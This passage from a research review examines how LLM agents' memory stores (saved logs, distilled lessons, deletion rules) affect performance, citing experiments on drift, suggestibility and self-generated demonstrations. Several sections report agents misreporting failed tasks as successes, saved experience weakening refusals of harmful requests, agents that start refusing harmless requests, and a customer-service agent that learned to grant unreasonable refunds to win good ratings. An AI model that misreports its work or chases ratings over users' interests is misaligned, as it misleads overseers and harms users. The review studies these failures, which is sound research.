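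Here f is the total number of times the retriever has picked the record, and each u is the evaluator's score for one of the tasks in which the record served as an example. For EHRAgent with the strict evaluator, n was 5 and β was 0.7. A record used as an example in ten tasks would therefore be kept only if the agent answered at least eight of them correctly, which is a demanding standard for an agent that answers about 39% of questions correctly.

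A combined version applies both rules. The published formula multiplies them, which would delete a record only if it failed both. But the combined version usually left fewer records than either rule alone, so it seems to have deleted records that failed either one.

The table shows the results as percentages of tasks completed successfully. The same evaluator decided what to save and what to delete. (The study's figures for runs without deletion vary by a few hundredths between its tables.)

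| Evaluator and agent | No deletion | Delete rarely used | Delete unhelpful | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, EHRAgent | 38.89 | 39.04 | 42.65 | 42.88 |
| Strict, AgentDriver | 50.94 | 50.94 | 51.81 | 49.81 |
| Strict, CIC-IoT Agent | 63.33 | 61.83 | 67.67 | 63.50 |
| Coarse, EHRAgent | 31.35 | 30.30 | 32.04 | 29.52 |
| Coarse, AgentDriver | 37.04 | 36.39 | 34.02 | 35.63 |
| Coarse, CIC-IoT Agent | 60.67 | 59.58 | 53.08 | 53.83 |

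With the strict evaluator, deleting unhelpful records improved all three agents. With the coarse evaluator, it lowered AgentDriver's success rate by 3 points and CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by more than 7, which left CIC-IoT Agent well below the 60.25% it achieved with a fixed store. An LLM that misjudges attempts can add bad records and later delete good ones. Deleting rarely used records was safer because it doesn't require judging their quality. It lowered performance by at most 1.5 points and removed more than half of each store.

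To see what the second rule was removing, the researchers compared tasks whose most closely followed record was later deleted with tasks whose record survived. The deleted records had about the same input similarity as the surviving ones but much lower output similarity. This fits the idea of misaligned replay but doesn't show that low output similarity caused the failures. A model might depart from a poor example for good reason and still fail because the task is difficult. For AgentDriver, the result is nearly circular if output similarity measures closeness to the correct path, because the rule deletes records that led to inaccurate paths.

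Deleting a record also leaves behind whatever the agent produced while following it. Suppose a faulty lesson tells a shopping agent to skip the delivery date. Deleting the lesson doesn't change the logs of purchases in which the agent skipped the date, and a model that later distils those logs may write the same faulty lesson again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later lessons, which they describe only as consistent with this mechanism.

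### When the agent judges its own success

Deployed agents rarely have a ground truth to check against, so the simplest alternative is to ask the agent whether it succeeded. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household robot that works this way. After each task, the LLM controlling the robot writes a report on what it did and whether the task succeeded. The software saves these reports, and the agent can search them before later tasks.

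The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then swap the mug and the cube. Every model except Qwen3 Coder completed the first task every time. On the swap, Claude 4 Sonnet always succeeded, DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of attempts, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% and GPT-4.1 in 44.4%. When the other three failed, they often reported success anyway. DeepSeek reported success after every attempt, so about a quarter of its reports on the swap were false.

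Shaji and colleagues then compared success with no saved reports and with up to three. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did slightly better with the reports. Qwen3 Coder improved slightly on the first task but did slightly worse on the swap. The researchers call the overall effect inconclusive, though memory generally reduced the number of actions and other tool calls the robot needed.

The researchers believe Qwen3 Coder's decline came from false success labels. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by correcting the labels and rerunning the agent. The DeepSeek result also suggests that false labels aren't the complete explanation, because DeepSeek labelled all its failures as successes and still improved slightly with memory. The starting positions never changed, so even a failed attempt may have contained useful information about where things were.

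### Does a model follow its own text more closely?

Xiong and colleagues' experiments show that a record's content affects what the agent does, but they don't show whether an agent follows its own record more closely than a human-written one with the same content.

Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, measured how easily a critique can sway a model, which they call its suggestibility. A critic wrote a comment on each question after seeing the correct answer, and then wrote a misleading comment after seeing a wrong answer presented as correct. The agent answered with one comment or the other in its prompt:

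suggestibility = accuracy with truthful critiques − accuracy with misleading critiques

On a set of ranking puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time with no help, 100% with truthful critiques and 26% with misleading ones, a suggestibility of 74 points. Misleading critiques therefore made it give up many answers it could have found by itself. On medical true-or-false statements, its accuracy fell from 70% unaided to 0.4% with misleading critiques.

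Meta's Llama 4 Scout was the least suggestible model and gained the least from memory. Its suggestibility averaged 56.2 points across seven datasets, while the other five models averaged between about 80 and 87. Across all 42 combinations of model and dataset, suggestibility correlated moderately (0.402) with the full memory system's improvement over no memory. Its correlation with the improvement over simply retrieving labelled examples was only 0.077 and not statistically significant. A model has to be open to outside information to learn from a record, but this also exposes it to records that are wrong.

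These figures probably overstate how closely an agent would follow an ordinary record. The critiques gave the answer to the exact question the agent faced, whereas a log of a similar task only suggests a method. The critic and the agent also used the same model every time, so the experiment can't show whether the agent followed the critiques because its own model wrote them or would have followed any text.

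*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a long task, models imitate their own earlier responses as if these were worked examples, and that a longer history makes the imitation stronger. This shows that a model's own output can act as a demonstration even when nobody intended it to, but the effect occurs within one task, with no retriever involved.

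*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) offers the most direct comparison of how models treat text by different authors. It gave models two conflicting passages, one written by an LLM and one found by a retriever, and the models tended to follow the LLM's passage. They did so even when a different LLM had written it, but the preference was usually strongest for a model's own text. The exception was the smaller of two Llama 2 models, which most favoured passages written by the larger one.

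This supports the idea that models favour their own text, but the models tested are now old and the texts were short factual passages. A passage written to answer a question may also address it more directly than one found by search, which would make it more persuasive whoever wrote it. None of these studies compared how closely an agent follows the same plan in its own wording and in a person's.

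### When past successes weaken refusals

Following a record closely can cause harm even if every record is a genuine success. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through real software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code. The agent's refusal rate was 99.4% before it gained the strategies and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

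A longer prompt alone might have caused this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in a broader study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents based on seven models collect experience only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful ones in a web browser and a simulated household. In all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents carried out more harmful requests after gaining experience.

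As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved records and padded the standing instructions to the same length. On the browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests at the start, 51% with retrieved records and 38% with the padding. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 48%, 64% and 49%. The increase therefore seems to come from the content of the records rather than their length. GPT-4o also behaved less safely when it retrieved more records, even though each was harmless by itself.

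Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the records all showing an agent carrying out a task and never declining one. When the agents also saved examples of refusals, they carried out fewer harmful requests but started refusing harmless ones too. But in the researchers' case analysis of the household tests, 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe did so mainly because a record helped the model produce correctly formatted output. In those cases, the agent may simply have become able to complete a harmful task that it had previously botched.

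It is also unclear whether authorship matters here. The padding contained no worked examples, so human-written demonstrations of harmless tasks might weaken refusals just as much. An agent's own records may be more dangerous in practice mainly because they accumulate without anyone deciding to add them.

Shao and colleagues describe a related problem in which an agent learns to pursue good ratings instead of the user's interests. They wrote 40 histories of past actions and feedback in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave each to an agent with a new request. In one medical case, the history led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories, but leading models did so in more than 60% of cases with them. The experiment shows that models will follow a misleading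 record, but it doesn't show that an agent would produce one, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

They also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds with its own growing memory. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before that, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is a clear example of how one record might change an agent's behaviour, but it comes from a single scenario with ten test requests at each check.

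Instructing agents to treat memories as references and decide independently helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. In the cases with written histories, unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found across 105 scenarios that stored user preferences, such as a dislike of spending money, also changed how agents filled in their tools' settings, even where the preferences didn't apply. Across eight models, settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. These memories weren't records of the agents' own work, but the results suggest that models are poor at ignoring irrelevant retrieved material.

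### Choosing records by whether they help

If similarity is a poor guide to usefulness, a system could try to learn which records help. Xiong and colleagues' second deletion rule does this in a simple way, but it gives every record retrieved for a task the same credit or blame for the outcome.

*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise method called BEAM. For each record, a small language model estimates how likely the record is to help with the current task. The estimate is a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose spread shows how certain the estimate is. For example, if every value is considered equally likely at first, one success in one trial gives an average estimate of 67% with a wide spread, while 97 successes in 100 trials give 96% with a narrow spread. BEAM draws a random value from each record's distribution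 and combines it with similarity to rank the records. The value drawn for an untested record is sometimes high, so the record can still be retrieved and tested.

After the task, BEAM tests each record's contribution by running the task again without it:

A = R − R₋ᵢ

R is 1 if the agent succeeded with all the retrieved records and 0 if it failed, and R₋ᵢ is the result without record i. An A of 1 means that the agent succeeded only when it had the record, and −1 means that it succeeded only without it. This measure misses records that duplicate each other. If two nearly identical logs both help, removing either one changes nothing and both score 0, which could happen often in a store full of similar logs. The score BEAM learns from therefore also includes the results of the runs in which the record was present:

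usefulness = λ(1 + A)/2 + (1 − λ)(R + R̄)/2

R̄ is the average result of the reruns that kept the record, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on five problem sets, in mathematics, science, philosophy, programming and a mixture of subjects. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged 53.44%, compared with 49.51% for the best competing memory system and 48.24% with no memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 54.57%, 52.14% and 48.56%. Two of the competing systems averaged slightly less than no memory with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When BEAM chose records by similarity alone, its accuracy fell on all three problem sets where the researchers tried this.

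BEAM's advantage may come partly from extra computation, because it makes several attempts at each problem and has a judge choose the best. On two of the problem sets, BEAM still did better than three competing systems given the same number of attempts, but this comparison left out A-Mem, the strongest competitor. To learn from a task, BEAM also needs to rerun it several times and get a reliable verdict, which is manageable for exam questions but much harder for an agent that makes real purchases.

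This method doesn't consider who wrote a record, so in a store that mixed demonstrations with an agent's own logs, it could keep choosing a demonstration for as long as the demonstration helped. The experiments didn't include such a store. Any flaw in the feedback would also affect which records the method chose. If the customer-service agent had learned which records were useful from its ratings, the record of the unreasonable refund would have ranked near the top.

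## Is it safer to keep past episodes or to distil them into lessons?

Consolidation turns records of particular tasks into general lessons. Designers use it because full records are long, and because a lesson might help with tasks that no stored record resembles. Agents can copy errors even from unaltered records, and consolidation adds another source of error because a model rewrites the records. The evidence so far suggests that keeping the original records is safer, and that much of the damage comes from rewriting lessons repeatedly rather than from writing them once.

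### How a lesson loses its conditions

Consolidation usually happens in rounds. After the agent finishes a batch of tasks, a model (often the one that runs the agent) reads the logs and writes a few lessons. After the next batch, the model reads the new logs alongside the existing lessons and may add, merge, reword or delete lessons. Some designs then discard the logs, so in later rounds the lessons are the only record of earlier tasks.

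Suppose an agent looks up orders in a large file. It uses binary search, which checks the middle line, discards the half that can't contain the order, and repeats. Its lesson might change like this:

1. First version: "Use binary search to find an order, but only when the file is sorted."
2. After a batch in which every file was sorted: "Use binary search to find orders in large files, which are normally sorted."
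3. After a merge with a lesson about finding customers: "Use binary search to find entries in large files."

Each rewrite looks reasonable given the model's input. But an agent that follows the third version on an unsorted file may report that an order doesn't exist when it does.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of lessons becoming too general after repeated rewriting in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful episodes, and the smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times, reading six episodes from the same collection each time. After 20 rounds, the lessons still linked the desk lamp to tasks that involve looking at an object under a light. After 200 rounds, 21 of the 38 lessons recommended lighting every target with the lamp, although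 only 8 of the 48 test tasks required it.

An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original ten lessons, 22 with the final 38, and 19 with none. Some of this decline may be because GPT-5-nano writes less well than GPT-5.4, so the result doesn't show how fast lessons get worse when a strong model maintains them.

### One pass or many

Zhang and colleagues compared several schedules for consolidating the same episodes into lessons. In one, a model read all the episodes and wrote the lessons in a single pass. In another, it did this separately for each type of task. In a third, called streaming, it received the episodes in small batches and updated its lessons after each one, as a working agent would have to.

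Besides ALFWorld, the study used simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a set of everyday apps (AppWorld). The researchers generally put every lesson into the prompt, without a retriever. This tests the quality of the lessons separately from retrieval, but a deployed agent that retrieves only a few might do better or worse depending on which ones it gets.

On ALFWorld, streaming scored between 17 and 38 percentage points below a single pass over the same episodes. Batches that mixed task types did more damage than batches of a single type. On WebShop, the success rate with lessons from the Agent Workflow Memory system fell from 64% after 8 examples to 20% after 128, which was no better than with no memory.

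One bad lesson can account for much of such a loss. In a set of eight WebShop lessons, one was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no rule for when to stop. When the researchers deleted it, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 in 50 to 14, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. The lessons had all been distilled from episodes that ended in successful purchases.

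### The 54% figure

The study's most striking result comes from ARC-AGI Stream, a series of puzzles the researchers built. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles belong to six families, including one that changes only the largest shape and one that changes only the shapes inside a frame. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can tell when a model has merged lessons that don't belong together.

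After ten rounds of streaming, GPT-5.4 solved 10 of 19 puzzles that it had previously solved without memory. The study's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives 54% as the accuracy. The model had access to correct solutions throughout, so bad source material can't explain its nine failures (47%). With single-pass lessons, it still solved all or nearly all of the puzzles.

Even the corrected figure probably overstates the effect. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with a single pass and 55.8% with streaming, a gap of 14 points.

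The perfect starting score is also questionable. In a larger set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory solved an average of 58.5%, or about 19, per run. The original 19 may therefore have been the puzzles it happened to solve in one run. If so, it would have missed some on a second attempt even without lessons.

The larger set gives better evidence. Accuracy on it was 55.1% after one round of streaming, close to the score without memory, and 38.5% after ten. The average after one round doesn't show that the model was solving a narrower range of puzzles. It now failed all ten attempts at 11 of the 33, so it must have become more reliable on some of the others.

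### What does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on new puzzles from the same families after 400 updates, each based on one puzzle.

| Material available to GPT-5.4 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6 |
| Lessons that the model may rewrite | 43.2 |
| Lessons that it may only add to | 50.0 |
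| Lessons that it may add to or delete, but not reword | 64.0 |
| Lessons that it may only add to, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0 |
| The original puzzles with their correct programs | 76.6 |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20. The results with rewriting varied by about 7 points between runs, and the three middle restrictions appear to have had only one run each, so the 6.8-point gain could be due to chance.

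Hiding the earlier lessons from the model isn't practical either, because it then can't avoid duplicating them. With batches of eight puzzles, it produced nearly five times as many lessons, which eventually no longer fitted into the prompt. At that batch size, allowing deletion improved accuracy but hiding the lessons didn't, which suggests that removing a lesson is safer than rewording it.

Keeping episodes worked clearly better than distilling them on ALFWorld. GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks with no memory, 91.1% with all the episodes in its prompt, and 75.3% with lessons from ACE, the best of three consolidation systems. Results on AppWorld were more mixed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks there with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with any selection of episodes.

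These comparisons only partly test an agent's own experience, because many of the episodes came from other models or from reference solutions. Outside the puzzles, each episode was a summary written by a model rather than a raw log. These summaries differed from distilled lessons mainly in that nobody merged or rewrote them later.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether long prompts could explain the decline. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. With badly degraded lessons, an automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, but those instructions included advice to treat the lessons as tentative hints.

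The researchers report that seven published memory systems all declined in at least one setting. However, they measured decline as the best score during a run minus the final score, which can't be negative and would usually be positive from random variation alone. Their test of OpenCode, a coding agent with full control over its own notes, is more informative because it also gives starting scores. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent solved 14 of 50 puzzles without notes, peaked at 20 with them, and then fell to 9. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 20 to 29 and then fell to 24, still above its score without notes.

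### When agents can choose

In another experiment, the agent had one store for episodes and another for lessons. After each batch, it could retain an episode, delete one, or consolidate several into a lesson. Zhang and colleagues compared this agent with one that had to consolidate every time and couldn't keep episodes between rounds, and with another that could retain and delete episodes but never consolidate them.

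The agent that was free to choose quickly filled its episode store and wrote few lessons. With batches of eight puzzles, it took 71 rounds to collect examples of all six families, which may explain why agents that had to write lessons immediately often mixed up the families. With batches of 32, the free agent consolidated about two and a half times as often, perhaps because it could see which puzzles belonged together.

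Almost all the benefit came from the episodes. When the researchers removed the episodes and left only the lessons, the free agent did no better than it did without memory. The agent that never consolidated did at least as well as the free one.

The abstract also claims that free agents doubled the accuracy of those forced to consolidate, but the ten repeated runs don't show this. After 400 rounds, the free agent scored 49.0% and the forced agent 43.2% with one puzzle at a time. The scores were 39.8% and 47.8% with eight puzzles, and 55.4% and 59.0% with 32. This may be because these runs tested only the lessons, not the retained episodes. The evidence for keeping episodes therefore comes mainly from direct comparisons between episodes and lessons, not from letting agents choose how to manage their memories.

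### Measuring semantic drift

It would help to detect this kind of decay before performance falls. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the term semantic drift for the gradual loss or distortion of meaning as a model repeatedly summarises its memory. In their example, a user's liking for mildly spicy food becomes a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They define the amount of drift after T updates as:

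δ = 1 − similarity(E(M_T), E(K))

M_T is the current memory, K is a reference that holds the truth, and E converts each into an embedding. The similarity is the cosine described earlier, and a similarity of 0.9 gives a semantic drift of 0.1. Semantic drift, like the summarization drift that Du describes, is separate from drift in the use share.

The formula's trusted reference, K, is an ideal that no working agent has. Lam and colleagues suggest approximating it with a log of raw observations that the agent can add to but never change. This would catch a lesson that departs from what happened. But if the agent carried out a purchase badly, the log would accurately record what it did, and a lesson that recommends doing the same again could score well.

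Comparing embeddings can also miss the changes that matter most. If "Never pay before checking the delivery date" becomes "Always pay before checking the delivery date", the instruction is reversed, but the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be very similar and the score low. If E represents a whole store of lessons, one reversed word would change the result even less. A useful lesson may also get a high score because it leaves out irrelevant detail from the long logs behind it. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a memory is safe or faulty.

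Lam and colleagues propose correcting the memory against the log every N updates. They argue that if each update adds at most a fixed error, the total error depends on N and not on how long the agent has been running. This assumes that each correction leaves only a small, bounded error, which is hard to achieve if a language model does the correcting. They didn't test the proposal in experiments.

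### Lessons and new kinds of task

Past episodes can mislead an agent when new tasks differ from old ones. Kim and colleagues found that general lessons carried over between kinds of coding task better than full logs did. In one case, an agent copied exact commands from a log of a machine-learning task into a different environment, where they caused errors. When given a lesson instead, the agent followed the general approach and worked out its own commands.

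This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. Kim and colleagues compared forms of record, whereas the sharpest declines in Zhang and colleagues' study came from updating the same lessons many times. In the puzzle experiment, lessons that the model wrote without seeing or changing earlier ones reached 70.0%, and episodes with solutions in ordinary language reached 70.4%, so distilling an episode once may lose little.

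The two studies also tested different kinds of transfer. Zhang and colleagues mostly used new tasks of familiar types, where the details in an episode are likely to apply, while Kim and colleagues moved records between domains, where such details can mislead. Neither result shows how lessons perform on new kinds of task after hundreds of rewrites. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a narrow stream of puzzles give some reason for concern, because the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

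An agent could reasonably write each lesson once from several related episodes, keep those episodes, and return to them whenever the lesson needs to change. It could then use lessons for unfamiliar tasks and episodes for familiar ones. But the store would keep growing, so the agent would depend more on its retriever to find the relevant entries.

### Keeping the author visible

Distillation also makes it harder to tell how much an agent relies on its own experience. If a store holds 100 human-written demonstrations and 900 of the agent's own logs, the availability share of the agent's experience is 90%. If a model distils those logs into 20 lessons and the software deletes the logs, the share falls to 17%. Yet the agent's experience may now reach more prompts, because a general lesson can match many tasks.

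Zhang and colleagues describe a case that shows why it matters if someone mistakes an unlabelled lesson for human-supplied knowledge. GPT-5.4 distilled lessons from both successful and failed attempts at puzzles, and two of the final five described letter-like shapes with strokes that had to move, though no such puzzles existed. The researchers traced the idea to a line that recurred in failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. The advice included detailed steps and read like knowledge about the puzzles, and nothing in its wording showed that it came from the agent's mistakes.

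They could trace lessons because their software made the model list the earlier lessons and tasks behind each new one, and saved a copy of the memory after every update. They traced one lesson back through these copies and found that an instruction about mirroring shapes had been replaced by one about recolouring them, and then by one about moving them. Such lists of sources can serve as origin labels, but they depend on the model naming its sources correctly.

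A useful origin label would identify the person or model that wrote the text, the episodes and demonstrations behind it, and each later rewrite. A lesson drawn from three of the agent's own purchases and one demonstration would need its own category, as would logs that people correct before storage. Lam and colleagues propose cryptographic proof that each record came from a trusted source. This could help keep out planted instructions, but it wouldn't distinguish a person's knowledge from the agent's own conclusions if the system trusts both.

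The label also has to change when the text changes. In one ALFWorld run, the memory system ExpeL kept a running vote count for each lesson. Its top lesson began as specific advice about examining one object with another and ended as a recommendation to prioritise actions that advance the current goal. The lesson's count rose from 28 to 99 because the software kept the old votes each time the model replaced the text. Anyone who saw only the final version would think that experience had confirmed it 99 times, and would need the original episodes to find out otherwise.

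## Do an agent's own plans work better than human-written demonstrations?

An agent with a large store of its own successful logs usually does better than the same agent with a handful of human-written demonstrations. The large store also covers more tasks and offers closer matches, so the advantage may not come from the agent having written the logs itself. None of the main experiments compares equal numbers of logs and demonstrations on the same tasks. The closest available comparisons suggest that how well an example fits the task matters more than whether the agent or a person wrote it.

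### The case for the agent's own plans

A log of a completed task contains actions that the environment has already accepted. A person might write "filter the results by price" when the shopping site responds only to a click on one particular element, whereas the agent's log has the exact command. This gives the log an advantage over instructions that nobody has run, but not over a demonstration that someone recorded while making a purchase.

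The agent's own plan is also within its model's ability, whereas a person may skip steps that seem obvious or tidy up a solution after finding it. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) examined this in mathematics, using solutions as training data rather than as examples in a prompt. Human solutions often gave the conclusion before the steps that support it. Models trained on them did about as well as models trained on LLM solutions without explicit reasoning when answers were chosen by majority vote among 64 attempts, but substantially worse on a single attempt. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the variety of human writing styles is partly responsible.

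An agent's own records also tend to match the tasks it faces, and nobody has to write them. But if the agent saves only verified successes, someone has to build the check that verifies them, which offsets some of the labour saved.

### The case for human-written demonstrations

A person can show the agent a method it wouldn't find on its own. An agent that stores only its successes gains nothing from a type of task it always fails, while a single demonstration might get it started. The agent may also keep using the first method that works. If it finds a laptop by paging through every search result, it will log that as the method to use, even though an employee would have shown it the search filters.

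Human-written demonstrations can also include requirements that no success signal checks, such as a delivery date, although people sometimes leave requirements out. If an agent ignores the date but passes the test, its log is still stored as a verified success, and a stricter filter can't remove it unless someone adds the date to the test.

### Growing a store from 18 human examples

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) is the most thorough test of an agent's own records. Its agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, worked on household chores (ALFWorld), database questions (InterCode-SQL) and Wordcraft, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. The agent's store began with 18 human-provided logs for ALFWorld (three for each of six task types), 10 for InterCode-SQL and four for Wordcraft (five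 according to the appendix).

The agent then attempted up to 3,500 training tasks in ALFWorld, 800 in InterCode-SQL and about 4,000 in Wordcraft. The environment checked whether each attempt succeeded. In ALFWorld the agent had to meet every condition of the goal within 30 steps, and in InterCode-SQL its query had to return the same result as a reference answer. The software saved only the successful attempts. Sarukkai and colleagues then measured performance on separate test tasks.

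Unlike the designs that retrieve once per task, this agent retrieved again at every step. The retriever scored each log by averaging the cosine similarity over several features:

score(τ) = (1/|K|) Σⱼ cos(qⱼ, τⱼ)

Here τ is a stored log, K is the set of features, such as the goal and the plan, and qⱼ and τⱼ are the embeddings of feature j in the current attempt and in the log. The software picked the step in each of the best-scoring logs that was most similar to the agent's current situation, and put a window of up to five steps around it into the prompt. After the first step, it measured similarity using the reasoning the agent had just written, which may have slightly favoured logs in the same model's phrasing.

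The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over five runs. The last three rows add methods for choosing among the successes.

| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All own successes added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| With selection of whole stores | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| With selection of single logs | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| With both | 93 | 82 | 69 |

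Plain accumulation gained 16 points on ALFWorld, 4 on InterCode-SQL and 9 on Wordcraft. Most of the improvement came early. On ALFWorld, the agent reached 84% after 100 training tasks, and the next 3,400 added 5 points.

Sarukkai and colleagues say in their abstract that the gains exceed those from upgrading the model to GPT-4o. But plain accumulation beat GPT-4o with the 18 human examples by only one point on ALFWorld, where GPT-4o completed 88% of tasks, so the two are better described as equal. On a conference poster, they estimate that keeping the smaller model would still save over $500,000 across a million ALFWorld tasks.

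The agent with only human examples also got several attempts at each test task, and one success was enough to count the task as completed. It completed 87% of ALFWorld tasks within two attempts and 96% within five, which is more than the agent achieved in one attempt with the best store. So it could already complete nearly all the tasks at least some of the time. Its own records seem to have made it more reliable at them, and there is little sign that they enabled it to do things it could never do before.

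### Choosing among successes

The five runs followed the same procedure but ended with noticeably different success rates. Sarukkai and colleagues think that small early differences grow, because a log saved near the start influences many later attempts, which are then stored too. They designed their two selection methods to take advantage of this.

The method for whole stores runs five agents side by side, each with its own store and the same human examples at the start. After 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on tasks, the software calculates for each store i:

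mᵢ = successes since the last check / tasks attempted since the last check

It then replaces the store that has the lowest m with a copy of the one that has the highest. Early checks use very few tasks, so the method sometimes removes the wrong store. It scored 2 points higher than plain accumulation on ALFWorld and showed no gain on the other benchmarks.

The method for single logs scores each log by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

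Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ)

The sums run over the tasks in which the agent retrieved log τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved the log during that task. If the agent retrieved a log 4 times during successful tasks and 12 times during failed ones, then Q = 4/16 = 0.25. A log retrieved in fewer than three tasks gets the average success rate as its Q. For each training task, the software keeps the successful log with the highest Q across all five stores.

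This added 8 points on Wordcraft, 2 on InterCode-SQL and 1 on ALFWorld. Combining the two methods gave the best results on ALFWorld and InterCode-SQL, but after only 100 ALFWorld training tasks the combination scored 81%, slightly below plain accumulation. Both methods need five times as many model calls during training.

Q measures association, not cause, and it gives failures extra weight. A failing agent often continues until it runs out of steps, so it retrieves logs more times than it would in a quick success. Choosing between logs of the same training task reduces the problem, since the agent probably retrieves those logs in similar situations.

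A further experiment shows that Q does distinguish more useful logs from less useful ones. Sarukkai and colleagues built a store from the lowest-scoring successful log for each task, and it did worse than the store of highest-scoring logs at every size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft. On InterCode-SQL, the difference appeared only in smaller stores. All these logs were verified successes, but an agent can succeed despite a bad decision, and another agent that follows its log may repeat that decision where it does more harm.

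### What the human examples contributed

By the end of training, the 18 human examples were a tiny part of the store. If the agent solved about three quarters of the ALFWorld training tasks, it saved some 2,600 logs, which puts the availability share above 99%. That share alone does not show that the human examples no longer mattered.

In an experiment on Wordcraft, an agent that started with an empty store improved as it collected successes, but after 4,000 training tasks it still hadn't caught up with one that started with five human examples. Sarukkai and colleagues believe those examples shaped how the agent reasoned and acted in its early attempts, and that this influence carried over into later records. If so, counting the agent's records as entirely its own work understates how much people contributed to the quality of many of them. The researchers ran this experiment on only one benchmark.

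### Expert logs, a stronger model's logs and the agent's own

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, started instead with a large store of expert logs. The experts are programs that come with the simulated environments ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so their logs serve as outside guidance but were not written by humans. The store includes the experts' failures, labelled as such.

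The main agent used Ministral 3-8B, a small model from Mistral. Without memory, it completed 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 10.4% of ScienceWorld tasks. With up to four expert logs in its prompt, it completed 64.2% and 35.2%, respectively.

Ferraz and colleagues divided the task types into easy and hard, and tested the agent on the hard ones. They used one version of the model with its original weights and another that was trained on easy tasks, with retrieved expert logs in its prompt, using a low-compute method called LoRA. They also varied what was in the store. For "own first attempts", the agent tried each test task without memory, and the software saved the log whether or not the attempt succeeded. The agent then tried the tasks again.

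| Records in the store | ALFWorld, original model (%) | ALFWorld, trained model (%) | ScienceWorld, original model (%) | ScienceWorld, trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 30.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Expert logs, hard task types | 44.3 | 91.8 | 20.3 | 47.9 |
| Expert logs, easy task types only | 8.7 | 41.5 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Expert logs, five per hard task type | 36.1 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
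| A stronger model's logs, hard task types | 44.3 | 90.2 | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| Own first attempts | 0.0 | 60.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Own first attempts and expert logs, hard task types | 34.4 | 93.4 | 17.2 | 29.7 |

The ALFWorld results show that task match matters. The trained model completed twice as many tasks with a store of only 15 logs, five for each hard task type, as it did with 1,748 expert logs of easy types. With those 15 logs, it also came within about 8 points of its result with the full store of 1,805.

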